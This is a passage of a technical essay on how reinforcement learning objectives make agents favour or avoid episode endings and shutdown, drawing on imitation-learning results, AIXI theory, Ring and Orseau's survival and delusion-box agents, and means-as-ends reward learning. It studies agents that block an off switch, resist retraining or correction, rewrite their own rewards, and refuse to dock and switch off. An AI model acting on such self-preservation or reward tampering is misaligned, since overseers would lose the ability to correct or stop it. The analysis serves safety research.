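The method learns a single score for being off, regardless of how the agent got there. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, tested it on five tasks in small grid worlds. In two of the tasks, only success ends the episode. In the other three, the agent can also end it by opening the wrong one of four doors, by opening a blue door before a red one, or by stepping into lava. Jena and colleagues compared the positive and negative formulas, the learned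 score for being off, and a "neutral" reward, log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the agent completed the task.

| Task | Positive reward | Negative reward | Learned score for the end | Neutral reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal | 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fetch a key, then reach the goal | 0 | 100 | 83 | 100 |
| Open the red door of four | 0 | 93 | 26 | 97 |
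| Open the red door, then the blue | 0 | 83 | 70 | 91 |
| Reach the goal, avoid the lava | 0 | 85 | 76 | 97 |

The agents with positive rewards almost always failed, and their episodes ran until the time limit. Jena and colleagues call this *survival bias*. To see why it happens, suppose the discriminator gives a reward of R for an action the expert would take and 0 for any other. An agent one step from the goal gets R for finishing and nothing afterward. If it instead alternates forever between a wrong action and a right one, it gets 0, R, 0, R and so on, for a discounted total of Rγ/(1 − γ²). This is more than R whenever γ is above about 0.618. At the usual 0.99, looping gives about 50 times as much total reward as finishing.

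The opposite fault, *termination bias*, showed most clearly when Jena and colleagues left the discriminator untrained and gave the agent a constant negative reward. In the room with four doors, the agent went to the nearest door and opened it. They report its success rate as 25 per cent, the rate expected by chance, in one part of the paper and 38 per cent in another. The agent did much better with negative rewards from a trained discriminator, so good demonstrations can largely overcome the bias.

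The learned score did worst in the room with four doors. Every demonstration there ended with a door opening, so ending was typical of the expert, and an agent could collect the reward for ending by opening any door. An agent trained this way could treat being switched off halfway through a job as just as good as finishing it. But the comparison used only three random seeds, and Jena and colleagues used their own version of the method, which learns only from the agent's latest attempts.

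Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, reports results that seem to contradict this. In six simulated control tasks, the positive formula scored between 0.91 and 1.10 on a scale where 1 is about as good as the expert. The neutral reward scored close to zero on three of the tasks and 0.32 on a fourth, and the negative formula scored close to zero on the same four. Wang presents the positive formula's success as conflicting with Kostrikov and colleagues' results.

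But the two tasks on which the negative formula did well, a running cheetah and a reaching arm, stop only at a time limit. The negative formula failed on the other four, where an episode ends early if the body falls or gets into a bad position. Termination bias predicts this pattern. Wang's results do count against the neutral reward as a general cure. Kostrikov and colleagues had already suggested why it might fail: early in training the discriminator easily recognises the agent's clumsy actions, so the rewards are mostly negative and the agent learns to end its episodes early.

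### The same bias in newer systems

Researchers still run into this problem when they decide how to reward the end of an episode. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) describes an agent that learns ventilator settings from patient records, partly by being rewarded for days the patient spends off the ventilator. Giving this reward only at the end made training very sensitive to the reward's weight, so the paper discusses giving it at every step. That would normally lead the agent to prefer longer episodes, but according to the paper, this reward avoids the problem because it shrinks to zero as an episode approaches its maximum length.

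Shrinking the daily reward as total time on the ventilator grows may not stop the agent from prolonging ventilation, depending on how the reward shrinks. Suppose that on each day of ventilation the agent receives 30 minus the total number of days the patient spends on the ventilator. The agent earns 10 × 20 = 200 for ten days and 15 × 15 = 225 for fifteen, so without discounting it would keep the patient on the ventilator for the extra five days.

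In *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent is a model that generates an image and then revises it until it declares the image done. Declaring a wrong image done subtracts 0.5 from the reward and declaring a right one done adds nothing, so the model breaks even on stopping only if it is certain the image is right. The researchers also tried adding a bonus for stopping at a correct image and a penalty for editing one that was already correct, which lowered the break-even confidence to 50 per cent. Accuracy fell from 82 to 79, and in 112 of the 116 final failures the model had declared a wrong image done.

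*CaPtain* (2026) reports the reverse problem in robot agents that act by writing code. In an earlier training run, the share of episodes in which the robot reached its goal but never called the command to finish had risen to about 20 per cent. To correct this, *CaPtain* added a small penalty for every action and every request after the first success, up to a total of 0.45. This penalty works like the greenhouse designer's hourly one, but it starts only after the job is done, when the designer wants the robot to stop.

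Some methods mistakenly leave failed episodes out of the average instead of scoring them at zero. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) studies agents that learn to reach goals from records of which states tend to follow which. If failure ends an episode, the states that would have followed are missing from the record, so the method overestimates how good risky actions are. As a simplified example, suppose a shortcut is worth 10 when it succeeds but ends in a crash four times out of ten. Counting crashes as zero gives it an average value of 6, while averaging only the attempts that survived gives 10. *Arrive and Survive* corrects for the missing states, and its agents survive more often and reach more goals.

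### When only the record stops

Trainers often cut an episode off after a fixed number of steps, say 1,000, so that the agent can practise from many starting points. The agent could have gone on earning rewards. Researchers call this cutoff *truncation*, as opposed to *termination*, where the task itself has ended.

For a robot that earns 1 a step at γ = 0.9, the target for the last step before the cut is 1 if the algorithm treats the cut as a termination, and 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 if it keeps bootstrapping. Pardo and colleagues argue that treating time limits as terminations is a common mistake in tasks that have no real time limit. In their example, a grid has one goal worth 50 and another worth 20, each move has a reward of −1, and training episodes stop after three steps. The standard agent learned to head for the closer goal, while an agent that kept bootstrapping at the cut learned to head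 for the 50 from anywhere on the grid. In another experiment, a bootstrapping agent trained on the Hopper task in 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps.

Later work supports treating time limits differently from true endings. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found that bootstrapping at time limits significantly improved results, particularly in two tasks where agents often reach the limit. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it standard practice to bootstrap at a time limit but not at a true ending.

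The same paper also uses a method between the two. When an agent breaks a safety rule, the simulation continues, but the algorithm multiplies the value of everything afterwards by a factor between 0 and 1. Here too, this deters the agent only if that value is positive. A factor of 0.9 lowers a future worth 10 to 9, but raises a future worth −10 to −9.

Sometimes the time limit is a real part of the task. Pardo and colleagues argue that the agent should then know how much time is left. With that knowledge, their agent in the Hopper task learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out. This gained it some distance and would have ended in a fall, but the fall would not have reduced its total reward because the episode would already have been over. A robot that maximizes the sum of its own rewards and knows it will be shut down at six o'clock likewise has no reason to care what state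 the greenhouse is in at five past.

### Which of these is a shutdown?

For an agent that sums its own rewards, a permanent shutdown is a true termination, because the agent receives no reward afterwards. Switching the agent off overnight and on again in the morning is closer to a truncation. But the people who train an agent decide how to record an interruption, and they can record a stop as a truncation even when the agent does nothing more in that episode.

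*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) compares the two ways to record an emergency stop. A human expert can end the episode by pressing the stop while a policy, the agent's learned rule for choosing actions, is in control. When the researchers recorded the stop as a termination, the expert intervened less often, even though they had set the reward added in this stage of training to zero throughout. But the policy's success rate also collapsed. The researchers conclude that the early ending alone was enough to cause this.

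If every reward were zero, stopping and carrying on would have the same return, and the policy would have no reason to avoid the stop. Something else in the objective presumably made carrying on worth more than zero. This may have been the training term meant to keep the policy close to its earlier behaviour. A lower rate of interventions also does not mean that the policy interfered with the stop, since it could have behaved in ways that gave the expert less reason to intervene.

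The researchers instead recorded the stop as a truncation, so the policy's estimates still include the rewards it would have expected from carrying on. These estimates are wrong, because those rewards never arrive, but losing future rewards no longer trains the policy to avoid the stop. The policy also learns nothing from the ending itself about why the expert stopped the episode, so a designer who wants to penalise the behaviour that led to the stop has to do so through the rewards.

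Neither choice has any effect if nobody presses the switch during training. The robot's estimates then come entirely from other endings, such as finished jobs and falls on a wet floor. When someone first reaches for the switch, the robot's behavior may depend on which of those endings it treats as most similar to shutdown.

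## What does an ideal learning agent assume about its own death?

By convention, programmers give the time after an episode a value of zero in most reinforcement learning. AIXI, a mathematical agent that nobody could build, assigns a similar zero because of the way it makes predictions. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined AIXI in 2000 as a gold standard for general intelligence.

On each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. As observations come in, it shifts weight towards the programs that predicted them. It then takes the action with the highest expected return under this weighted mixture. No real computer could do this, because there are infinitely many programs to run. AIXI is defined as if it could run them all,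 so a lack of computing power can't explain any strange attitude it has to being switched off.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, repeat a common comparison between AIXI and a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, and doesn't think the game is computing the player's own thoughts. Nothing in the game can kill the player, which is a problem if the agent is a machine inside the world it is learning about. Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, argued that AIXI therefore has no concept of its own death. For example, if it noticed grit on its camera lens, it might expect to see better after smashing the camera with an anvil.

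### The probability left over

AIXI's predictions have a feature that might supply the missing concept. Suppose that after some action its model gives a probability of 0.6 to seeing a potted plant, 0.3 to seeing an empty pot, and nothing to any other observation. These add up to 0.9, so 0.1 is missing. Mathematicians call a set of probabilities that may add up to less than 1 a *semimeasure*, and the shortfall is the *semimeasure loss*:

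L = 1 − (sum of the probabilities of all possible next observations)

The shortfall arises because some programs in the mixture stop, or run forever without producing another observation. AIXI can't leave those programs out, because no algorithm can identify them in every case.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the loss as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying on that step. AIXI chooses each action based on the history up to its latest observation. If the next observation never arrives, AIXI never acts again, so death in this sense is a permanent shutdown.

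To find out how AIXI scores death, Martin and colleagues add an observation to the model that means "dead". This observation receives all the missing probability, so the probabilities now add up to 1. Once it occurs, it repeats forever with a reward of zero, which makes death an ordinary absorbing state. Martin and colleagues prove that every policy has the same expected return in the new model as in the old one, because the change adds only zeros to the sum.

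AIXI behaves as if death gives zero reward, although its definition never mentions death. Martin and colleagues conclude that an agent can reason effectively about death without representing it explicitly. Someone searching such an agent for the reward it assigns to being off might find nothing, even though that reward affects every choice the agent makes.

### When the rewards are negative

Two theorems follow for an agent that already knows how its environment works and has at least one action with a nonzero expected return. If no reward is negative, the agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it at once, because that action has an expected return of 0 and another has a higher one. If every reward is negative, the agent takes a fatal action whenever it can, because 0 is then the best return available.

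Shifting the reward range from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 can therefore turn an agent that avoids death into one that seeks it, just as adding a constant to every reward can change the best choice in a task that may end early. In both cases, a programmer can fix the problem by adding an explicit death state to the model and shifting its reward along with the others. Without that state, AIXI's model represents death only as missing probability, whose value stays at zero however the other rewards are shifted.

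Martin and colleagues therefore describe the reward range as a way to control how strongly the agent tries to preserve itself, and tentatively suggest that designers could use negative rewards as a safety measure. They also warn that the agents engineers build may behave differently, since AIXI cannot be computed.

### Why survivors grow confident

An agent that has to learn about its environment also has to learn how dangerous that environment is, but it can't learn anything from its own death.

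Suppose a robot has to cross a loose board, and each crossing has a 10 per cent chance of destroying the robot. It starts by giving equal probability to the true hypothesis and to a false one that is identical except that the board is safe. Surviving a crossing has a probability of 0.9 under the true hypothesis and 1 under the false one, so each successful crossing multiplies the odds of the true hypothesis by 0.9. After 10 crossings, the robot gives the true hypothesis a probability of about 26 per cent. After 44, that probability is below 1 per cent, and the robot puts its chance of dying on the next crossing at about one in a thousand, although the real chance is still one in ten.

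Martin and colleagues prove a general version of this. Each time AIXI survives a risk, the probability it assigns to the true, risky environment falls relative to that of a "normalised" version, which is identical except that nothing in it is fatal. In the long run, its estimate of the chance of death on the path it is taking falls to zero, however dangerous that path is. The theorem assumes that a computer program could describe the true environment.

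The reasoning behind this result is sound by ordinary standards, though they call the result counterintuitive. Imagine a thousand robots, half with safe boards and half with dangerous ones. After 44 crossings, all 500 robots with safe boards are still running, along with about 5 with dangerous boards. A survivor that is 99 per cent sure its board is safe has judged the odds correctly. But the 5 with dangerous boards are just as sure, and they will keep crossing.

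AIXI's growing confidence applies only to the risks it takes. Martin and colleagues give the example of an agent that can stay where it is or jump off a cliff and certainly die. AIXI never jumps, and an agent that stays put would observe the same things whether the cliff was safe or fatal, so AIXI never gains evidence that the cliff is harmless. It becomes sure that it will live forever, while still believing that it would die if it jumped.

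An agent that must find out what the cliff does faces a different danger. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) considers agents with a strong guarantee that they will eventually do as well as possible in any environment. To have that guarantee, an agent must keep trying everything. The paper proves that such an agent will eventually cause every conceivable event, including its own destruction, unless it can no longer cause that event. The proof assumes that the environment doesn't offer near-perfect rewards forever, since those would give the agent a reason to stop exploring.

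### Is the missing probability really death?

Hutter has since questioned the death interpretation. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) say they know of no strong arguments that semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a chance of death, and suggest that it could just as naturally represent ignorance. When a program stops producing output, it stops predicting, but the world it was describing may continue.

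Cole Wyeth explains the reasons more informally in his post *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*. In AIXI's model, the sequence of observations is most likely to end after histories that a short program can identify. Some of these may involve the agent's destruction, but many have nothing to do with danger. AIXI could also expect its body to be destroyed without expecting its observations to end. For example, it might predict a black camera image and motors that no longer respond. Bensinger had made a related point in the comments on his own post: a program that halts predicts the end of everything, not a world that continues without AIXI.

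These objections don't refute the theorems, but they make it less clear that the theorems are about shutdown. If the robot expects to see a black image after someone switches it off, then it values being off according to the rewards it predicts from then on. The theorems give a score of zero only to the probability that the model doesn't assign to any observation.

Wyeth and Hutter handle the missing probability with a set of candidate models. If a model assigns 0.6 to a potted plant and 0.3 to an empty pot, the missing 0.1 could belong to either or be split between them, so the true probability of a potted plant could be anything from 0.6 to 0.7. Each candidate distributes the missing probability differently over the next observation and everything that might follow it. Wyeth and Hutter then score a policy by its expected return under the least favourable candidate. This is a mild form of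 maximin, because the agent assumes the worst only about the missing 0.1 and averages over the other 0.9 as usual.

If the lowest possible reward is zero, this worst-case score equals AIXI's standard one. The worst outcome after a prediction breaks off is then zero reward on every later step, which gives the same total as death. An agent that avoids actions with a high semimeasure loss may therefore be avoiding death or making a pessimistic guess about something it can't predict, and its choices would be the same in both cases.

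### The perilous environment

We can only tell the two readings apart in an environment where the lowest reward isn't zero. Wyeth and Hutter describe one, which they call "perilous". On each step the agent can take a safe action, which gives a reward of 1, or a risky action, which gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards count for half their value on the first step, a quarter on the second, an eighth on the third, and so on.

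An agent that always plays safe has an expected return of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or 1. An agent that always takes the risky action has a probability of 1/2 of collecting the first reward, 1/4 of collecting the second and 1/8 of collecting the third. If death pays zero, its expected return is

2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/8 + …) = 2/3

The agent therefore plays safe. On the worst-case reading, however, the lowest reward that could follow a broken-off prediction is 1, because this environment has no reward of zero. Wyeth and Hutter point out that the risky policy is then worth more than 2/3, but they don't give the new value. It can be worked out from their numbers. On step t, the agent gets 2 with probability 1/2ᵗ and at worst 1 otherwise, which makes an expected reward of 1 + 1/2ᵗ. Weighting each step as before gives

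(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) + (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 1 + 1/3 = 4/3

The risky policy now beats the safe one, since the worst it can lead to is the reward that the safe policy pays anyway.

The table shows what happens when we shift both rewards by the same amount. Only the 1 and the 2/3 in the first row come from Wyeth and Hutter, and we calculated the rest the same way.

| Rewards (safe, risky) | Safe policy | Risky policy if death pays 0 | Risky policy in the worst case |
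|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| −1, 0 | −1 | 0 | −2/3 |

If death gives zero reward, the agent plays safe in the first row and takes the risk in the other two. On the worst-case reading, it takes the risk in all three rows, each time by a margin of 1/3, because the lowest reward shifts with the others. Negative rewards also don't make death especially attractive to a worst-case agent, because it treats the missing probability as the worst possible life.

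The worst-case reading can be badly wrong if the missing probability really is death, even though it sounds like the safer one. In the first row, it credits the agent with a reward of 1 on every step after the interaction has ended, but the agent will never receive those rewards. An agent that used this reading would take a one-in-two risk of destruction on every step because it would overlook the rewards it would lose if destroyed.

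A further option is to share out the missing probability among the observations that the model does predict, in proportion to their probabilities. Researchers call this Solomonoff normalisation, after Ray Solomonoff, who developed the method of prediction that AIXI uses. In the perilous environment, the risky action then never ends anything and simply pays 2 a step, so the risky policy is worth 2. (An agent that happened to survive a long run of risky actions would approach the same figure, since the normalised environment is the one that survivors come to believe in.)

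One mathematical result supports treating the missing probability as ignorance. Suppose every second digit in a string of 0s and 1s copies the digit before it, and an adversary chooses the rest. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* reports that Solomonoff's original method can fail to learn this rule, whereas the normalised version always learns it. Wyeth takes this as some support for normalisation. That makes sense if the missing probability is unallocated, but much less sense if it is a real chance that the string will end. The result also covers only deterministic rules and concerns how well a method predicts, so it doesn't show what a robot should expect when someone is about to switch it off.

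Wyeth is also doubtful about pessimism, because he sees no obvious philosophical reason to assume the worst about the missing probability, even if it represents ignorance. A reader of his post replied that an agent can't steer events it knows nothing about, so those events will probably turn out worse for it than the ones it can steer. This seems a fair reason to expect somewhat less reward than usual, but it is far too weak to justify expecting the lowest reward forever. Wyeth also wrote a short introduction to the joint paper, *AIXI with general utility functions*, in which he says the joint paper is an early conference paper without complete proofs and its implications need further study.

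### How much risk of death is worth taking?

Suppose that the missing probability is the probability of death, and that rewards run from 0 to 1, so that no outcome is worse than dying. Martin and colleagues' theorem then implies that the agent avoids *certain* death if it has a better option. The theorem doesn't rule out accepting a risk of death, and the agent may do so, like the greenhouse robot that would risk its motor to pot one more plant.

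Let S be the expected return of a safe option, R the expected return of a risky option if the agent survives it, and p the probability that the risky option kills the agent. If death is worth 0, the risky option is worth (1 − p) × R. It beats the safe option whenever p is below the break-even risk:

p* = 1 − S/R

If death is worth some other amount D, the break-even risk is (R − S)/(R − D). Lowering D reduces this risk and makes the agent more cautious, but as long as R is greater than S and D is finite, the agent will still accept a small enough risk of death.

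In the perilous environment, playing safe forever is worth 1. Taking the risky action once and then playing safe is worth 1.5 if the agent survives, because the first reward of 2 is weighted by half and so contributes 1, and the safe rewards after it contribute 0.5. The break-even risk of death is therefore 1 − 1/1.5, or one in three. The actual risk is one in two, so the agent plays safe.

Now suppose the risk is 30 per cent instead. The risky action is worth taking on the first step, and since the agent faces the same choice on every later step, it takes the risk each time. Its chance of surviving ten steps is 0.7 to the tenth power, or less than 3 per cent. The agent will almost certainly die early, even though the safe policy would have let it run for ever. It chooses the risky policy because the expected return is about 1.08, slightly more than the safe policy's return of 1.

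Heavy discounting explains part of this, since the agent gives half its total weight to the next reward. A more patient agent has more to lose, so it accepts less risk. With the same two rewards and a discount factor of γ, the break-even risk on each step is (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), which is one in three at γ = 0.5, about 9 per cent at 0.9 and about 1 per cent at 0.99. The risk never reaches zero while γ is below 1.

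The risk of death an agent will accept also depends on how much reward it already expects. Bensinger imagines an AIXI that jumps off a cliff because it suspects there is a large reward at the bottom. If rewards can't exceed 1 a step, the best it could find there is a reward of 1 on every step for ever. An agent that already earns 0.9 a step would therefore never accept more than a 10 per cent risk of death to get it. An agent that earns only 0.1 a step would accept a risk of up to 90 per cent for the same reward, although death is the worst outcome for both.

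## What changes when the objective rewards the agent's own continuation?

AIXI avoids death only because death ends its rewards. An objective can also reward the agent directly for continuing to run, which makes shutdown bad by that objective even if nothing else depends on it. Such an agent would be no more willing to stop if a better agent were going to replace it.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, define a simple agent of this kind. They take an agent modelled on AIXI and place its code inside the environment, where events can alter or delete it. On each step, a device outside the environment runs whatever code it finds there. If c₀ is the agent's original code and cₜ is its code at step t, the *survival agent* scores step t as

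uₜ = 1 if cₜ = c₀, and uₜ = 0 otherwise

It tries to make the expected total over the next m steps as large as possible, with every step counting equally.

Suppose the greenhouse robot has this objective, with m = 60, and the colleague would pot all 60 remaining plants perfectly. A robot that counts every plant would then let the switch work. The survival robot scores 0 if it is switched off and 60 if it stays on, so it blocks the switch. It would do so even if blocking spoiled every plant in the greenhouse.

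The formula gives full reward whenever the code is intact, whether or not it is running. This makes no difference in Ring and Orseau's model, because the outside device runs the code on every step. But a real off switch cuts the power and leaves the code on the disk, so a robot using this formula would still receive full reward while off. To give the robot a reason to block the switch, the objective has to count only the steps on which the original code is running. The greenhouse examples below use that version.

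### Why an update counts as a death

If someone deletes the survival robot's code, its score falls to 0 on every later step. The same happens if someone corrects a single error in the code, even if the correction lets the robot pot twice as many plants. The corrected robot keeps working, but the survival robot has as much reason to resist the correction as to resist being shut down.

The loss lasts only as long as the change. If engineers restore the original code after 10 steps, the robot loses 10 of its 60 points. Ring and Orseau show that even brief losses can shape what the agent learns. In their example, one of two actions deletes the agent's code for one step and then restores it. Once the agent is confident enough that the action does this, it never takes that action again, so it would never find out if the action later became harmless.

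How much an agent loses also depends on what its objective counts as the same agent. The table gives the robot's loss in three situations under four objectives, measured in plants for the objective that counts plants and in steps out of 60 for the others.

| What the objective counts | Robot goes off, colleague finishes perfectly | Robot goes off, exact copy takes over | Engineers retrain the robot to work faster |
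|---|---|---|---|
| Every potted plant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Original code running on this robot | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Original code running on any robot | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Original code or any retrained version running on any robot | 60 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that counts retrained versions as itself has no reason to resist retraining, but it still blocks a shutdown that leaves no version running. If the objective adds up the running time of every copy, the robot also has a reason to copy itself. Ten copies that each run for 60 steps score 600 in total, and switching one off loses 60.

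An agent can also judge a successor by its results, without any rule about which successors count. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe a framework, due to Orseau and Ring, in which the agent treats its future versions as part of the environment. The agent has to convince itself that a new version would behave well, but it can judge a radical redesign by the same standard as leaving its code alone. A plant-counting robot of this kind would favor an update that saved more plants.

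*Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) introduced the Simpleton Gambit, a thought experiment that shows how far the pursuit of reward can conflict with survival. In the version given by the Alignment Forum's *Simpleton Gambit*, an agent can get a larger reward than it could earn in any other way, but only by modifying itself so that it can never again do anything except some default action. A robot that earns 1 for each plant it pots, and could pot 55 more, would accept the gambit for a reward of 1,000. The survival robot would refuse however large the reward, because the reward adds nothing to its score and its new code would score 0 from then on.

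### When the agent can set its own reward

An agent whose objective doesn't mention survival can still behave like a survival agent if it controls its own reward signal. Ring and Orseau model this control as a *delusion box*, meaning any mechanism that lets the agent rewrite its own inputs. Their reinforcement learning agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, so it sets the box to give a reward of 1 at every step.

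The agent does not have to be certain that the box exists to try using it. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Trying to use the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), which assumes a full reward whenever there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box once P is above 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner. This threshold is about 67 per cent for an agent that expects an average reward of 0.5, and about 91 per cent for one that expects 0.9.

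Once the box outputs 1 on every step, potting more plants can't raise the agent's reward, and only losing control of the box can lower it. The agent's total reward over the next m steps is then the number of those steps on which its original code stays in charge. The survival agent maximises this same number.

Ring and Orseau make this argument for a special case. The agent's code can be only the original or a "simpleton", a program that always takes the same action and sets the box to report 0. The box can fake the reward while leaving the agent's other information accurate, so the agent can still watch for threats. The agent already knows how its environment works, and it looks the same number of steps ahead as the survival agent. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect the same behavior eventually from an agent that has to learn about its environment, but they don't prove it. They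 call their results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs.

The equivalence between the reward-maximising agent and the survival agent depends largely on the simpleton. If someone rewrites the agent's code but leaves the box stuck at 1, the reward keeps coming, so the reward-maximising agent loses nothing from a change that is a total loss for the survival agent. The equivalence is more convincing for shutdown, because an agent that is off is usually assigned a reward of zero. Even then, it fails if rewards run from −1 to 0, because the best reward the agent could fake is 0, which it would also get for being off.

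The argument is less clear for an agent that seeks a goal. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent gets a single point when its observations show that it has reached the goal, and the point loses half its value with each step of delay. If this agent could fake the necessary observations in 2 steps but would need 6 steps to reach the goal honestly, it would also try to use the box, even with only a one-in-sixteen chance that the box exists.

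But this agent can't fake success and still see the world accurately, because it would have to replace the observations that warn it of danger. It might first find a safe place to use the box, or create one by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. It might instead pursue the real goal, or use the box because the real goal is too dangerous to pursue. Ring and Orseau conclude that its behaviour depends heavily on the goal. Since the goal counts only once, the agent has nothing left to protect after reaching it.

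An agent whose objective rewards correct predictions has a similar dilemma. It can use the box to give itself inputs that are easy to predict, but then it can't see anything that might destroy it. An agent that seeks knowledge avoids the box because faked inputs teach it nothing. It still needs to keep its code intact, but only so that it can learn, because its objective doesn't reward survival itself.

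### Bonuses for staying upright

Robotics researchers often deliberately reward an agent for surviving. The software library Gymnasium provides simulated bodies that an agent learns to move. For several of them, the default reward includes a fixed bonus for every step on which the body is "healthy", which mostly means that it hasn't fallen over. The table gives the current defaults for *Humanoid*, which has two legs and two arms, and for two simpler bodies, the one-legged *Hopper* and the two-legged *Walker2D*.

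| Body | Bonus per step | Reward per step for moving forward | Main conditions that end the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 5 | 1.25 × speed | Torso height below 1.0 or above 2.0 |
| Hopper | 1 | 1 × speed | Height 0.7 or below, or a tilt of 0.2 radians (about 11°) or more |
| Walker2D | 1 | 1 × speed | Height below 0.8 or above 2.0, or a tilt of more than 1 radian (about 57°) |

Each task also subtracts a small penalty for forceful movements and stops after 1,000 steps. Before the current version, a bug gave the agent the bonus on every step, even when it wasn't healthy. This made almost no difference if a fall ended the episode. But if a researcher had turned that rule off, a humanoid lying on the floor would have received the same bonus as one on its feet.

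*HuMBLE* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, still uses a constant bonus of this kind, both to discourage the robot from ending the episode early and to keep the total reward positive. Without the bonus, the penalties could outweigh what an untrained robot earns by moving, and it would then get the most reward by falling over immediately. The designer is deliberately using the survival bias that spoiled some imitation learning.

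The stated goal in Humanoid is to walk forward as fast as possible without falling. A humanoid that stands still for all 1,000 steps collects a bonus of 5,000. One that walks at 1 metre per second earns 6.25 a step, bonus included, but if it falls at step 700 it ends with only 4,375. Without the bonus, the same walk would earn 875 and standing still would earn nothing.

More generally, let b be the bonus, w the weight on forward speed and v the speed. If we ignore penalties and discounting, walking beats standing still only if the agent stays up for more than this fraction of the episode:

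b/(b + wv)

At 1 metre per second, the fraction is 80 per cent for the humanoid and 50 per cent for the hopper. The humanoid would have to move at 4 metres per second to bring its fraction down to 50 per cent.

A bonus can also defeat the task during learning, even when good walking would earn more than standing still. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) tested a method that makes small random changes to an agent's policy and moves towards the changes that earn more. With the bonus, the method found policies that stood still for a thousand steps. An agent has to fall over before it can learn to walk, and the bonus meant that those early falls lost it reward. The researchers solved this by subtracting the bonus during training and restoring it only to evaluate the finished policies. They also objected to the reward thresholds of 2,500 and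 5,280 that others had used to judge success on Humanoid, since a humanoid could pass 5,000 by standing still and falling forward at the end. *Multitask Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning with Long and Short Episodes* (2022) reports the same problem and the same remedy in a later version of Humanoid.

Removing the bonus can make performance worse. *Learning to Locomote* trained a two-legged walker with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, and measured each policy without the bonus. A bonus of 1 gave by far the best results. With no bonus, the agent had too much trouble discovering a basic gait, and with a bonus of 5 it collected the bonus and neglected the rest of the task.

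Unlike the bonus for Ring and Orseau's survival agent, the bonus for these agents depends on posture, whatever code is running, so they lose nothing by being retrained but do lose reward if they are shut down. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a bonus of 5 per step forever is worth 500, and a humanoid that is only standing still would lose all of it if someone cut the power.

### When a means earns a reward of its own

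Designers can also reward an agent for continuing to run without meaning to. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe one way this can happen, which is by confusing reward with value. A state's reward is how good it is in itself, while its value includes everything it is likely to lead to. For the greenhouse robot, holding a scoop of compost has no reward but a high value, because a potted plant usually follows.

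The confusion can arise when an agent learns its rewards from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. Suppose one clip ends with the robot holding compost and another with its gripper empty. People choose the compost because of what comes next. The standard learning method assumes that they are comparing only the rewards inside each clip, so it treats holding compost as rewarding in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their model of how people choose, this can replace reward with value completely. The proof covers unlimited comparisons between single steps that start from the same state, where the comparisons link all the states together. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture, which they write, apart from a change of scale and zero point, as

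learned reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

A small share β of value can ruin the agent's behaviour. In the paper's example, an agent waits in a common state with a reward of 0 until it reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1. There it can stay, or move on to the goal, which has a reward of 20 and sends it back to the start. If the agent has a one-in-fifteen chance of leaving the common state on each step, a full round takes 17 steps on average and earns 19, or about 1.12 a step. Staying in the intermediate state for ever earns −1 a step, the worst possible average.

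Suppose the learned reward for the intermediate state is 1.3 instead of −1, and the goal still has a reward of 20. A full round earns 21.3, or about 1.25 a step, which is less than the 1.3 for staying put. The agent therefore stays in the intermediate state for ever, although its learned reward for the goal is about 15 times as high. This happens once β exceeds about 13 per cent, according to formulas from Marklund and colleagues. They also prove that any fixed share of value, however small, traps the agent if the goal is rewarding enough and hard enough to get back to.

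Marklund and colleagues consider a case in which people *want* the agent to shut down, so each step towards shutdown is useful as a means. Suppose the greenhouse owner wants the robot to go to its dock in the evening and switch itself off, which has a true reward of 10. Standing at the dock has no true reward, but its value is nearly 10 because the robot is one step from finishing. If the learned reward for standing there includes just 2 per cent of that value, the robot gets about 0.2 for every step it waits, whereas it can get the 10 for switching off only once. At γ = 0.99, waiting at the dock for ever is worth about 20, twice as much as switching off. The robot therefore stays on, because shutdown, the intended goal, has become a loss of about 10.

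Marklund and colleagues describe this as treating self-preservation as an end in itself. That seems slightly too strong here, since the reward is for standing at the dock and the robot stays on to collect it. Survival would more clearly be an end if people preferred clips in which the robot recharged in time, and the learning method assigned reward to a charged battery in itself. That robot would have a reason to stay charged even with no plants left to pot. Tests that try to distinguish survival as an end from survival as a means need situations like this one, with no task left to explain the behaviour.

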